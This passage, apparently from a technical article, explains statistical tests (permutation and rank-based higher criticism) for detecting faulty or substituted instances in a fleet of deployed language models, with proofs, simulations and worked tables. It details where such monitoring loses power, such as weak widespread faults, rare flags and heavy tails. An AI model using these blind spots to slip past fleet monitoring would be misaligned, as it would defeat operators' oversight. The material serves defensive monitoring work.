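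The effect is tiny when faults are sparse. Suppose each of 2,000 instances supplies 50 scores, and a fault raises the averages of 12 instances by 3 standard errors. A faulty row in the real table has 50 faulty scores, while a shuffled row has 0.3 on average. The pooled mean rises by 0.0025 standard deviations of a single score, which is less than its own standard error of 0.0032, and the pooled standard deviation rises by about 0.05%. At a threshold of 3 standard errors, the average excess of instances above the threshold would be about 3.6 standard deviations if the operator knew the healthy distribution, and about 3.5 with the shuffled estimate.

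Stoepker and colleagues proved a general version of this for a standard class of distributions. Fewer than about $\sqrt n$ anomalous streams shift the pooled mean and variance by no more than the usual random error, provided the streams are long enough for the anomaly in each score to be small.

The permutation test can miss a weak fault that affects many instances. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 are faulty, but each faulty instance's average score rises by only half its standard error. An operator who knew the healthy distribution would find this easily, because about 115 more instances than expected would lie above the healthy mean, an excess of 5.1 standard deviations. But permutation calibrates the test against the pooled scores, and the faulty ones raise the pooled mean by 0.15 of that standard error. Almost exactly half of the instances lie above the new mean, as in any healthy fleet. At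 higher thresholds the average excess stays below one standard deviation, so the test has almost no chance of detecting the fault.

With so many faulty instances, the fleet average would normally be the best statistic, but shuffling cannot calibrate it because every ordering of the pooled scores has the same average. To use it, the operator would need a trusted baseline from outside the fleet. Stoepker and colleagues expect the permutation test to need much longer streams for such widespread faults, with $t$ growing at least in proportion to $n$.

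A single blatant fault can also distort the shuffled tables. Suppose one of the 2,000 instances gives scores 10 standard deviations too high. The test will easily detect that instance, but shuffling spreads its 50 scores across about 2.5% of the rows and raises their averages. At a threshold of 3 pooled standard errors, the shuffled tables then average about 4.1 rows above the threshold, while the healthy instances in the real table contribute only about 1.9. Because of this difference, a few subtler faults could go undetected. When Stoepker and colleagues looked for local outbreaks in Dutch Covid-19 data, they first used the permutation maximum test to remove the obvious outliers and then ran HC on the remaining municipalities. An operator can likewise isolate a plainly broken server and then run HC on the remaining instances.

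## How small a deviation the permutation test can detect

The permutation test keeps false alarms at the chosen rate, but this doesn't ensure that it detects anomalies. It may lose power because the healthy distribution is unknown. This loss can be measured against an oracle test, a version of higher criticism that uses the true distribution. Stoepker and colleagues proved that for a standard class of distributions the permutation test has the same detection boundary as the oracle. In their simulations it lost little power even in finite samples.

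### The optimality theorem

The theorem covers one-parameter exponential families. Healthy scores can have any distribution $F_0$ whose upper tail falls off at least exponentially fast. A fault of strength $\theta$ multiplies the healthy probability of each score $x$ by

$$f_\theta(x) = \frac{e^{\theta x}}{\varphi_0(\theta)}, \qquad \varphi_0(\theta) = \int e^{\theta x}\,dF_0(x),$$

so high scores become more likely and low ones less likely. Dividing by $\varphi_0(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With normal scores, the fault raises the mean and leaves the spread alone. With yes-or-no flags, it multiplies the odds of a flag by $e^\theta$. For example, a fault that raises the flag rate from 1% to 5% changes the odds from 1:99 to 1:19, a factor of 5.2, so $\theta$ is 1.65.

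As in the normal model, $s = n^{1-\beta}$ instances are faulty. The strength of the fault is

$$\theta = \sqrt{\frac{2r\ln n}{\sigma_0^2\,t}},$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of a healthy score. When $\theta$ is small, the fault raises an instance's average by about $\sqrt{2r\ln n}$ standard errors, so $r$ means the same as before. Suppose that $\beta$ is between 1/2 and 1 and that $t$ grows faster than $(\ln n)^3$. Then

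$$r < \rho^*(\beta)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{every test fails in the limit}, \qquad r > \rho^*(\beta)\ \Rightarrow\ \Pr(p \le \alpha) \to 1 \ \text{ for every level } \alpha > 0,$$

where $p$ is the permutation p-value of HC and $\rho^*$ is the detection boundary for normal averages. The first half applies to the oracle test too, so knowing the healthy distribution would not lower the boundary. The permutation maximum test reaches the same boundary only when $\beta$ is at least 3/4.

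The exponential form matters because it makes the average a sufficient statistic, so nothing else in a stream adds information about the fault. This isn't true of some other distributions. Suppose healthy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a fault adds 0.01 to each. The average of 100 scores moves by only 0.35 standard errors, which is too little to detect. But no healthy score can exceed 1, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 faulty scores does.

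The condition on $\beta$ keeps faulty scores too rare to distort the pooled mean and variance. When the observed HC, $\hat T$, is positive, the proof bounds the p-value by $K/\hat T^2$, where $K$ is the number of thresholds, so $K$ must grow more slowly than any power of $n$. The bound holds because a high score shuffled into one row is unavailable to the others, so the number of rows above a threshold varies no more than a binomial count would. With eight thresholds, an HC of 13 guarantees a p-value below 5%, though in practice a much lower HC is usually enough.

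### Why the streams have to be long

The condition on $t$ comes from the chance that a shuffled row passes a high threshold. If $M$ is the distance of the largest single score from the pooled mean, in standard deviations, then

$$\hat P_q \le \exp\left(-\frac{q\ln n}{1 + \frac{M}{3}\sqrt{\frac{2q\ln n}{t}}}\right).$$

Without the second term in the denominator, the bound would be $n^{-q}$, which is roughly the tail probability of a normal average. The second term accounts for the chance that a few very high scores land in the same row. When scores have exponential tails, $M$ grows like $\ln(nt)$, so the term vanishes only if $t$ grows faster than $(\ln n)^3$.

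Shorter streams should be enough when the tails are lighter. For the maximum test, Stoepker and colleagues conjecture that stream length only has to grow faster than $(\ln n)^2$ when the tails are as light as a bell curve's, and faster than $\ln n$ when the scores are bounded. The formula suggests the same rates, because $M$ grows like $\sqrt{\ln n}$ in the first case and does not grow in the second.

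These are growth rates, so they don't give a minimum number of scores for any particular fleet. For 2,000 instances, $(\ln n)^3$ is 439, but 439 scores is not a threshold. If healthy instances are flagged on 1% of outputs, $M$ is about 10. At $q = 1$, the second term is then 1.8 for 50 scores and 0.9 for 200, and it reaches 0.1 only at about 17,000. Since the formula is only an upper bound, simulations are a better guide to real fleets.

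### Simulations against the oracle

The main simulations had 1,000 streams of 48 scores each, with either 12 or 3 anomalous streams. One set used normal scores and the other used exponential scores, which have the heaviest tails that the theorem allows. Each permutation test used 1,000 shuffles and a 5% significance level, and the researchers repeated every setting 1,000 times. They calibrated the oracle with 10,000 simulations. The permutation test had only slightly less power than the oracle for both kinds of score and both numbers of anomalous streams.

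The length of 48 is $(\ln 1000)^2$ rounded up, while $(\ln 1000)^3$ is 330. So the test worked well on shorter streams than the theorem might suggest.

The researchers also varied the length of the streams, with 12 anomalous streams and a signal slightly above the boundary. Power was close to the oracle's even for very short streams, except at $t = 1$, where it is necessarily zero.

The simulations made the fault in each score stronger as the streams got shorter, so they don't show that a handful of scores can reveal a subtle fault. With exponential scores and a fault exactly on the boundary, the anomalous mean is 1.25 times the healthy mean when $t$ is 48, but 3.3 times when $t$ is 4. For even shorter streams, the required fault was too strong to be defined in the exponential model, so those simulations started at four scores.

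For an operator, the size of a detectable fault therefore depends mostly on how many scores each instance supplies. With 12 faulty instances in a fleet of 2,000, the boundary is 1.62 standard errors. That is optimistic for a fleet of this size. If averages are normal, the maximum test would detect a fault on the boundary only 13% of the time, and HC probably wouldn't do much better with so few faulty instances. At 3 standard errors, the maximum test alone would succeed 86% of the time. Here are both shifts in standard deviations of a single score:

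| Scores per instance | Boundary | 3 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 800 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

### What goes wrong with a normal approximation

Some earlier methods calibrate HC by shuffling but use a normal distribution to calculate how many streams should pass each threshold. Stoepker and colleagues compared this approach with their own method, which also uses shuffling to estimate the chance that a stream passes each threshold. They tested both on 100 streams, 12 of them anomalous, with four or six exponentially distributed scores per stream. Their method had clearly higher power, though the gap was smaller with six scores than with four because averages of more scores are closer to normally distributed.

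The paper gives $\beta \approx 0.64$ for this comparison, but 12 anomalous streams out of 100 give 0.46. The printed value is right for 12 out of 1,000. If the count of 12 out of 100 is correct, the anomalies were too common for the theorem to apply.

The shortcut loses power because it underestimates how often healthy streams score high by chance. The average of four exponential scores lies more than 4 standard errors above the mean with probability 0.0023, but the bell curve gives 0.00003. In a healthy fleet of 100, about one table in five has at least one such average. A single one gives an HC score of 17.7 at that threshold under the bell curve, instead of the unremarkable 1.6 it gives under the correct probability.

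More than 5% of the shuffled tables contain such an average and so have an HC of at least 17.7. The real table's HC must exceed that to be significant at the 5% level, so the test will miss a moderate surplus of high averages, which is what HC is supposed to detect.

### Resampling each stream

Delaigle, Hall and Jin (2010), in *Robustness and accuracy of methods for high dimensional data analysis*, instead calibrate each stream using only its own scores. They divide the stream's average by its estimated standard error, which gives Student's t statistic. They estimate how this statistic varies by chance by bootstrapping the stream, which means repeatedly drawing samples from its scores with replacement. HC then counts the streams whose t statistics exceed their own bootstrap thresholds.

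The bootstrap mainly corrects for skewness, a lopsided distribution. If $\gamma$ is the skewness of a single score, the chance that an average of $t$ scores lies more than $x$ standard errors above its mean is approximately

$$\left(1 - \Phi(x)\right)\left(1 + \frac{\gamma x^3}{6\sqrt t}\right),$$

provided the correction is small. Exponential scores have a skewness of 2, so even with 400 scores the chance of passing 3 standard errors is about 45% higher than the bell curve predicts. For the t statistic the error has the opposite sign and is twice as large, but the statistic copes better with heavy tails. Bootstrapping removes the leading skewness error. In simulations with skewed, heavy-tailed scores, 10,000 streams and 100 scores per stream, the bootstrap version of HC behaved much like a version that knew the true distribution, while the normal version did not.

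Healthy streams can have different distributions as long as they have the same known mean, which is useful to an operator. However, the guarantee holds only in the limit, whereas the permutation test's guarantee holds for any sample size. The proven boundary is also higher when faults are relatively common and streams are short. For 31 faulty instances out of 2,000 with 50 scores each, the formula gives 1.00 standard errors instead of 0.86.

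The method needs a lot of resampling too. Delaigle and colleagues recommend at least $100/\alpha$ bootstrap samples to estimate a threshold that a healthy stream exceeds with probability $\alpha$. At a level of 1 in 2,000, that is 200,000 samples for each instance. The method also fails when flags are rare. If healthy instances have 50 outputs each and 1% of outputs are flagged, about 60% of these instances have no flags. Every bootstrap sample from such an instance is all zeros, so the t statistic is 0/0.

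An operator with only one number per instance can still avoid assuming a normal distribution if healthy values are symmetric about zero. Arias-Castro and Wang (2013), in *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, sort the values by absolute size, largest first, and add up their signs. If $S_k$ is the sum of the first $k$ signs, the test statistic is the maximum of $S_k/\sqrt k$. For the values 9, 7, −2, 6 and −1, the sorted signs are +, +, +, −, −, and the maximum is $3/\sqrt 3$, or 1.73. In a healthy fleet each sign is a fair coin toss, so the distribution of the statistic is known exactly. For normal values, the test has the same detection boundary as HC.

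An operator can satisfy the symmetry assumption by giving each instance and the trusted reference copy the same prompt and subtracting one score from the other. If the two copies behave alike and answer independently, the difference is as likely to be +5 as −5. The operator needs a separate run of the reference copy for each instance to keep the differences independent of one another.

### A worked case with yes-or-no flags

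Rare flags are a hard test of the theory because their distribution is very lopsided. Suppose healthy instances get a flag on 1% of their outputs, and 12 of 2,000 instances have a fault that raises the rate to 5%. With 50 outputs per instance, the fault raises an instance's average by 2.84 standard errors, well above the boundary of 1.62. If the averages were bell-shaped, about eight instances would lie more than 3 standard errors above the healthy mean, compared with 2.7 expected by chance.

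The real counts follow a binomial distribution, and they give a less encouraging picture. This table shows how many instances reach various numbers of flags on average:

| Outputs per instance | Flags | All healthy | Standard deviation | 12 faulty | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 or more | 27.6 | 5.2 | 33.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 4 or more | 3.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 5 or more | 0.29 | 0.54 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
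| 200 | 7 or more | 8.6 | 2.9 | 19.1 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 8 or more | 2.0 | 1.4 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| 200 | 9 or more | 0.42 | 0.65 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

With 50 outputs, the excess is hard to tell from chance. The best single-cut-off rule that meets the 5% level raises the alarm when at least two instances have five or more flags, and it detects the fault only 46% of the time.

With 200 outputs, the fault is easy to detect. If an operator raises the alarm when at least six instances have eight or more flags, the chance of a false alarm is less than 2%, and the chance of missing the fault is about 1 in 1,000.

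The permutation test isn't given the healthy rate of 1%, but it loses little power as a result. The 12 faulty instances raise the pooled rate to 1.024%, so the shuffled tables have about 2.4 instances with eight or more flags, compared with 2.0 at a rate of 1%. That is still far fewer than the 11.5 in the real table.

A normal approximation makes the chance of several flags on a healthy instance far too low. With 50 outputs, four flags is 5 standard errors above the healthy mean, and the approximation gives a chance of about one in three million for four or more. The true chance is about one in 600, nearly 5,000 times as high. The usual half-step correction for counts still gives a chance 160 times too low. With 200 outputs, the uncorrected approximation's chance of eight or more flags is about 100 times too low.

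Suppose three instances each have four or more flags out of 50, which is normal for a healthy fleet of 2,000. If an operator uses a bell curve to estimate the chance of an instance having that many flags, the higher criticism score at that threshold is 117, which falsely suggests a serious problem. Estimating the chance by shuffling instead gives a score of about −0.1.

### Instances that misbehave on only a few outputs

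When a server garbles only one answer in 50, its average may barely move, and counting extreme scores can work much better. Compare two faults in instances that supply 200 normally distributed scores each:

| | Shift of the average (standard errors) | Scores more than 3 standard deviations above the healthy mean |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy instance | 0 | 0.27 |
| Every score raised by 0.2 standard deviations | 2.8 | 0.51 |
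| 2% of scores raised by 4 standard deviations | 1.1 | 3.6 |

If 12 of 2,000 instances have the second kind of fault, their averages are below the detection boundary. But about six of them have four or more extreme scores, while on average only 0.35 healthy instances have that many by chance. The first kind of fault moves the average a lot but hardly changes the number of extreme scores.

An operator can run the permutation test once on the original scores and once on a flag for extreme scores, splitting the false-alarm rate between the two tests. The tests remain exact even if the flag's cut-off comes from the same data, for instance by flagging the highest 1% of all the scores in the table.

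The measurements in *API-TAIL* give an idea of how well such counts work on real text. When Qwen3.8-Flash replaced some of the answers from Qwen3.8-27B and answers were at most 30 tokens long, the audit had the following power:

| Share of answers replaced | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

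Across all 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length, median power with 200 requests was 0.99 at 10% substitution and 0.55 at 5%. So with a few hundred answers, counting extremes is good at finding faults that affect 10% of answers but often misses those that affect 5%. These figures don't carry over directly to a fleet. Finding one bad instance among 2,000 takes stronger evidence than auditing one endpoint, but a fleet test can also combine evidence from several faulty instances.

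Many systems record only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. When the researchers calculated scores from those alone, power against their main substitute on long answers fell from 0.69 to 0.08, because much of the evidence was in tokens outside the top 20. An operator who counts extremes should therefore calculate surprisal from the full list of token probabilities.

### Heavy-tailed scores

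Some scores have heavier tails than any exponential family allows. For example, an agent's running time or cost may usually be modest but occasionally reach hundreds of times the average. One such value can dominate the average of a whole stream, so you can infer little about the other outputs from a high average. Stoepker and colleagues conjecture that with Pareto tails, where the chance of exceeding $x$ falls only as a power of $x$, the length $t$ must grow faster than $n$ for the usual boundary to hold. In a large fleet, that could mean thousands of scores from each instance.

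Surprisal is safer because its tail is at most exponential when a model picks its tokens from its own unmodified probabilities, and the theorem allows exponential tails. Each token with surprisal above $x$ has a probability below $e^{-x}$, so the chance of picking any such token is at most $Ve^{-x}$, where $V$ is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Flags and judges' ratings on a fixed scale are bounded, so they have no heavy tail.

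It would be risky to choose a test by estimating how heavy the tail is. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) examines whether the tail shape of toxicity scores can distinguish four language models. Preregistered checks exposed three kinds of error, each of which would have produced a publishable false positive. One came from scores with a fixed maximum, and another from trying different cut-offs for where the tail begins. After correcting for these errors, the researchers found that tail shape added no information beyond the average and the size of the extreme scores.

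A simpler remedy is to cap the scores at a high percentile of the whole table, or to replace them with flags or ranks.

If the averages themselves have heavy tails, counting the instances above a threshold may be the wrong approach. In *Detection of sparse mixtures*, Arias-Castro and Ying (2019) studied the case where each stream supplies one value, the healthy distribution is known, and a fault adds a fixed amount $\mu$ to the value. They found that under power-law tails HC does not reach the detection boundary, but a scan statistic, which counts the values inside an interval and searches over all intervals, does.

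The reason is that the faulty values cluster around $\mu$, while the healthy values above $\mu$ spread over an enormous range. If the chance of a healthy value above $x$ falls like $x^{-a}$, about $n\mu^{-a}$ healthy values lie above $\mu$, but only about $n\mu^{-a-1}$ lie in a narrow window around it. The faulty values have to outnumber the random variation in these counts, which is roughly the square root of each. Ignoring constants, the smallest detectable shifts are

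$$\mu \approx n^{(2\beta-1)/a}\ \text{ for HC}, \qquad \mu \approx n^{(2\beta-1)/(a+1)}\ \text{ for the scan statistic}.$$

With 30,000 streams, 13 of them faulty, and $a = 1$, HC needs a shift of about 170 times the typical size of a healthy value, and the scan statistic needs a shift of about 13 times that size.

Arias-Castro and Ying also ran simulations with 30,000 values from Student's t distributions. The scan statistic did better than HC when the tails were heaviest but worse when they were lighter, although in theory it should do better for every power law. Both tests needed stronger faults than the theory predicts.

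The scan statistic's advantage also depends on the fault adding nearly the same amount to every faulty instance. If one faulty server takes ten times as long as normal and another takes 500 times as long, they don't form a cluster. An operator could calibrate a scan by shuffling, but each shuffled table of 2,000 instances has about two million intervals to check.

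## Comparing instances prompt by prompt with ranks

The pooled permutation test assumes that all of a healthy fleet's scores come from one distribution, but some prompts are harder than others. Every healthy copy of a model will probably have higher surprisal on a poem in Welsh than on the capital of France. If every instance answers both prompts, each real row has one high score and one low score, but a shuffled row can have two high scores.

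Shuffling scores across prompts usually reduces power rather than causing false alarms. A hard prompt raises every instance's real average equally, but it makes the shuffled averages differ. Suppose the variance between prompts is three times the variance between answers to the same prompt. The shuffled averages are then twice as spread out as the real ones, so a fault that raises an instance's average by 3 standard errors looks like a shift of only 1.5.

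An operator can avoid this by moving scores only within their own column, so that Welsh poems are compared only with Welsh poems. Stoepker, Castro and Arias-Castro (2023), in *Sparse Anomaly Detection Across Referentials*, build a version of higher criticism on this idea and also replace the scores with ranks. Their null hypothesis gives each column $j$ its own unknown distribution:

$$H_0:\ X_{ij} \sim F_{0j} \ \text{ for every instance } i.$$

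A column (a "referential" in the paper) can hold the scores for one prompt, one task or one kind of measurement. Its values only need to have an order, so an operator could include requests that timed out by ranking a time-out above every completed answer.

### Four instances and three prompts

Here is an invented table of surprisal scores, with each score's rank within its column in brackets:

| Instance | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Mean score | Mean rank |
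|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 (2) | 7.9 (1) | 3.0 (2) | 4.03 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.0 (1) | 8.8 (3) | 3.4 (3) | 4.40 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 1.9 (4) | 9.5 (4) | 4.1 (4) | 5.17 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 1.5 (3) | 8.1 (2) | 2.8 (1) | 4.13 | 2.00 |

Instance 3 has the highest score on every prompt, but the pooled maximum test gives a p-value of 0.89. Most shuffles put two of prompt B's scores in the same row, and any such row has an average above 5.17.

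With ranks, a healthy instance has one chance in four of coming top on each prompt, so it comes top on all three with probability 1/64. The chance that any of the four instances does this is 1/16. For higher criticism (HC), the expected numbers of instances reaching mean ranks of 2.5 and 4 are 2 and 0.0625, and the observed number is 1 at both thresholds. The excess is −1 standard deviation at the lower threshold and 3.78 at the higher one, so HC is 3.78. If all four instances are healthy, HC reaches 3.78 only when one of them comes top on every prompt, so the p-value is again 1/16. If instance 3 also came top on a fourth prompt, the p-value would fall to 1/64.

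If a judge had scored prompt B on a scale 100 times as large, that column would dominate the mean scores, but the ranks would be the same.

### The statistic and its fixed null distribution

Let $R_{ij}$ be the rank of instance $i$ on prompt $j$, from 1 for the lowest score to $n$ for the highest, and let $Y_i$ be the instance's mean rank over $t$ prompts. The test counts the instances whose mean rank is far enough above the middle:

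$$N_q = \#\left\{i : \frac{Y_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R} \ge \sqrt{\frac{2q\ln n}{t}}\right\}, \qquad \bar R = \frac{n+1}{2}, \qquad \sigma_R^2 = \frac{n^2-1}{12}.$$

As before, HC is the largest excess over the expected count, in standard deviations, across many values of $q$.

In a healthy fleet without ties, each column of ranks is the numbers 1 to $n$ in random order, whatever the scores measure. The null distribution of HC therefore depends only on $n$ and $t$, so an operator can compute it in advance. For 2,000 instances and 50 prompts, the operator simulates perhaps 100,000 tables of random ranks once and stores the critical values. These values work every hour, for every model version and kind of score, as long as the table size stays the same. If the scores are independent, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level for any sample size.

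Stoepker and colleagues recommend spacing the values of $q$ by $1/(\ln n)^2$, rounded slightly, up to $3t/(2\ln n)$. No higher threshold is needed, because even an instance that ranks highest in every column has a mean rank that exceeds the middle rank by less than $\sqrt3$ times the standard deviation of a single rank.

Fixing the null distribution in advance also prevents a badly broken server from hiding subtler faults, which can happen in the pooled test. The broken server takes up only one rank in each column, so it lowers any other instance's rank by at most one.

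### What survives ranking

Ranking discards the size of a score and keeps only its position among the others. Let $U_{ij}$ be the share of healthy scores on prompt $j$ that lie below the score of instance $i$. For a healthy instance, $U_{ij}$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. For a faulty one, define

$$\mu_i = 2\sqrt3\left(\frac1t\sum_{j=1}^t \mathbb{E}[U_{ij}] - \frac12\right), \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \frac{12}{t}\sum_{j=1}^t \mathrm{Var}(U_{ij}).$$

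The constants make $\mu_i = 0$ and $\sigma_i^2 = 1$ for a healthy instance. Stoepker and colleagues proved that, in the limit, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the only properties of the faulty scores that affect whether the test detects them. Their proof requires $t$ to grow faster than $\ln n$ but more slowly than $n$. They think the upper bound is an artefact of the proof, and their exploratory simulations support this.

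The mean of $U_{ij}$ is easy to interpret because it is the faulty instance's win rate, the chance that it scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy instance on the same prompt. (A tie counts as half a win.) For 12 faulty instances out of 2,000, these are the win rates at the detection boundary and at a more realistic shift of 3 standard errors:

| Prompts | Win rate at the boundary | Win rate at 3 standard errors |
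|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.6% | 62.2% |
| 200 | 53.3% | 56.1% |
| 800 | 51.7% | 53.1% |

As the number of instances $n$ grows, higher criticism can detect a single faulty instance if its mean rank is more than $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard errors above the mean expected for a normal instance. For 2,000 instances and 50 prompts, that threshold is a win rate of about 66% against the other instances.

The test uses only an instance's average rank, so it can miss a fault that would be obvious on a chart. In an example adapted from the paper's appendix, a judge scores half of healthy answers between 0 and 1 and the other half between 2 and 3, while a faulty instance's answers always score between 1 and 2. No healthy answer scores in that range, but the faulty instance beats half of its peers on average, so its mean rank stays in the middle.

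### Erratic and unusually steady instances

A faulty instance may have more variable scores than its peers, or less variable ones. Cai, Jeng and Jin, in *Optimal Detection of Heterogeneous and Heteroscedastic Mixtures*, worked out the detection boundary for normal data in which the anomalies have their own variance. The rank test has a boundary of the same form, with $\sigma^2$ now measuring the variance of a faulty score's position relative to a healthy one's. For $\sigma^2 < 2$, it is

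$$\rho(\beta,\sigma) = \begin{cases} (2-\sigma^2)\left(\beta - \tfrac12\right), & \tfrac12 < \beta \le 1 - \tfrac{\sigma^2}{4}, \\[4pt] \left(1 - \sigma\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & 1 - \tfrac{\sigma^2}{4} < \beta < 1. \end{cases}$$

For $\sigma^2 \ge 2$, the boundary is zero up to $\beta = 1 - 1/\sigma^2$ and follows the lower formula after that. When $\sigma = 1$, this is the boundary from before. For a fleet of 2,000, it gives the following shifts in standard errors:

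| $\sigma^2$ | 12 faulty | 31 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0 |

Erratic instances are easier to detect because their mean ranks vary more, so some of them pass a high threshold by chance. The maximum $\sigma^2$ is 3, which occurs when an instance beats almost all its peers on half the prompts and loses to almost all of them on the rest. In theory, 13 such instances in a fleet of 2,000 are detectable even though they rank no higher or lower on average than the others.

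In practice they aren't, because with 50 prompts about 2.7 healthy instances exceed a threshold of 3 standard errors by chance, and the 13 erratic ones add only about half an instance. A better way to find them is to rank each score's distance from the middle of its column. An instance that swings between extremes would then rank near the top on every prompt. Stoepker and colleagues suggest something similar as a two-sided version of the test but have not analysed it.

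### The price of ranks

Ranks discard information, so the test generally needs a somewhat stronger fault than one that uses the scores themselves. For the exponential families of the pooled theorem, a fault has to be stronger by a factor of at most

$$\Upsilon_0 = \frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt3\,\left(m_0 - \mu_0\right)},$$

where healthy scores have mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and $m_0$ is the average value of the higher of two independent healthy scores. This factor is about 1.023 for normal scores and 1.15 for exponential ones. It is exactly 1 for scores spread evenly over an interval and higher for every other distribution. An operator can make up the difference with more prompts, about 5% more for normal scores and a third more for exponential ones. This comparison assumes that all prompts have the same distribution, which is the case where ranks are least needed.

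Using ranks loses more sensitivity when a fault produces a few very large scores. In the earlier example, a fault raises 2% of an instance's 200 scores by 4 standard deviations. This raises the instance's mean score by 1.1 standard errors but its mean rank by only 0.5, because a rank doesn't show how far a score lies above the others. Flagging extreme scores is still better for detecting such a fault.

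Ranks can also help when faulty scores vary less than healthy ones. The faulty scores then bunch in the middle of the healthy distribution, where a small shift moves them past many peers. If healthy scores are normal and faulty ones have half their standard deviation, ranking magnifies the shift by about 24%. With 12 faulty instances out of 2,000, the rank test's boundary is then 1.67 standard errors of a healthy average, compared with 2.15 for the best possible test based on average scores.

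The gain is largest for scores with very heavy tails, such as an agent's costs. The Cauchy distribution is the extreme case. It has no mean, and the average of 50 scores varies as widely as a single score. The rank test can still detect a shift in such scores. With 50 prompts and 12 faulty instances out of 2,000, its detection boundary is a shift of 0.42 times the distance from the median within which half of all healthy scores fall.

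### Simulations and the Friedman test

One of the two main simulation designs had 1,000 streams of 7 scores each, with 3 anomalous streams, and the other had 10,000 streams of 10 scores each, with 4 anomalous streams. The researchers tested at the 5% level and repeated each setting 1,000 times. With so few scores per stream, only strong faults are detectable. At the detection boundary, a faulty stream's win rate is about 75% in the smaller design and 74% in the larger one.

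Stoepker and colleagues compared the rank test with an HC test that used the true healthy distribution. In the smaller design they also ran the pooled permutation test, which took too long with 10,000 streams. They gave all columns the same distribution so that the pooled test would be valid. The losses from ranking were close to what the theory predicts. The rank test was more powerful than the pooled test for evenly spread scores, and more powerful than the test that used the true distribution for steady faults. With Cauchy scores, both tests based on averages were weak and the rank test did much better.

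They also included a classic test by Milton Friedman from 1937, which ranks scores within columns in the same way. It then combines the squared deviations of all the mean ranks:

$$Q = \frac{12\,t}{n(n+1)}\sum_{i=1}^n \left(Y_i - \frac{n+1}{2}\right)^2.$$

The Friedman test is a poor way to find a few faults in a large fleet, because every healthy instance adds noise to the sum. In a healthy fleet of 2,000, $Q$ averages about 1,999, with a standard deviation of about 63. Three faulty instances, each shifted by 4 standard errors, add only about 48. If mean ranks are close to normal, the Friedman test detects this fault about 19% of the time, while a test of only the highest mean rank detects it about 86% of the time. The simulations confirmed that the Friedman test is unsuitable, particularly for large samples.

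### An application to tablets

The researchers applied the rank test to quality measurements from a drug factory. The data come from *Big data collection in pharmaceutical manufacturing and its use for product quality* (Žagar and Mihelič, 2022) and cover 1,005 production batches of a cholesterol-lowering tablet, made between November 2018 and April 2021. Each batch corresponds to an instance, and each type of measurement to a prompt. Hardness in newtons and impurities in per cent have different scales and distributions, so shuffling them together would make no sense.

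Stoepker and colleagues tested the six product subfamilies that had more than 100 complete batches. They used two measurements from an intermediate stage of production (hardness and the variability of tablet weight) and three from the final product (drug release, residual solvent and total impurities). They chose measurements they could reasonably assume were independent. For example, they did not use both tablet weight and tablet thickness, because a third factor may influence both.

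The lowest of the 12 p-values was 0.07, for the final measurements of subfamily 23. (The paper's discussion lists it as subfamily 25, but the results table has no subfamily 25.) The researchers recommended investigating these batches, which is a sensible precaution. The evidence is weak, though, because 12 independent tests of healthy data would produce at least one p-value of 0.07 or lower about 58% of the time.

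An HC test that assumed normally distributed measurements gave a p-value of 0.04 for the final measurements of subfamily 13, compared with 0.74 for the rank test. Skewed data may explain the difference. Total impurities average about 0.1% across all the batches but reach 0.6%, and a few values that high can look anomalous under a normal distribution.

Nobody knows whether any of the batches were really anomalous. Žagar and Mihelič report that every measurement was within its specification limits, and that the highest impurity and solvent readings were at most half the permitted maximum. The application therefore shows how to run the test on mixed measurements, but it can't show how well the test finds real faults.

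### Yes-or-no flags and ties

Flags are hard to turn into ranks because most instances get the same score. If 1% of healthy answers to a prompt contain a stray character, about 1,980 of 2,000 instances tie. The basic version of the test breaks ties at random, as Zhu and colleagues do in their rank test for single endpoints. This keeps the false-alarm rate correct but makes the ranks mostly random.

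For flags with a healthy rate of $p$, the price of ranks works out to

$$\Upsilon_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3p(1-p)}}.$$

This is 1.15 when half of healthy answers are flagged, 1.9 when 10% are, and 5.8 when 1% are. At 1%, the operator would need about 34 times as many prompts to make up the loss. In the earlier example, a fault raised the flag rate from 1% to 5%. With 200 outputs from each instance, the fault raised an instance's average score by 5.7 standard errors, which made the 12 faulty instances easy to detect. With random tie-breaking, it raises the mean rank by only 0.98 standard errors, below the boundary of 1.62.

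A better option is midranks, which give tied instances the average of the ranks they share. If one of four instances is flagged, the other three share ranks 1, 2 and 3, so each gets 2, and the flagged one gets 4. A flagged instance's midrank is always exactly $n/2$ higher than an unflagged one's, however many instances are flagged on that prompt. An instance's mean midrank therefore rises in direct proportion to its number of flags, so ranking loses no information about the flag counts.

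However, the null distribution of midranks depends on the pattern of ties, so the operator can't look up critical values in advance. It has to shuffle the midranks within each column and recompute HC after each shuffle, and it should set the thresholds by the midranks' own spread. Stoepker and colleagues also tried a shortcut that compares midranks with the stored distribution for untied ranks. On the tablet data, the shortcut gave similar p-values, but for flags with a 1% rate, the stored distribution is about 5.8 times too wide and the test would miss most faults.

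If a flag comes from a judge's numerical rating, the operator can avoid most ties by ranking the rating instead of the flag. Surprisal can also tie, since nearly every healthy copy will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Ranks therefore work better with open-ended prompts than with short factual ones.

### Sending the same prompts to every instance

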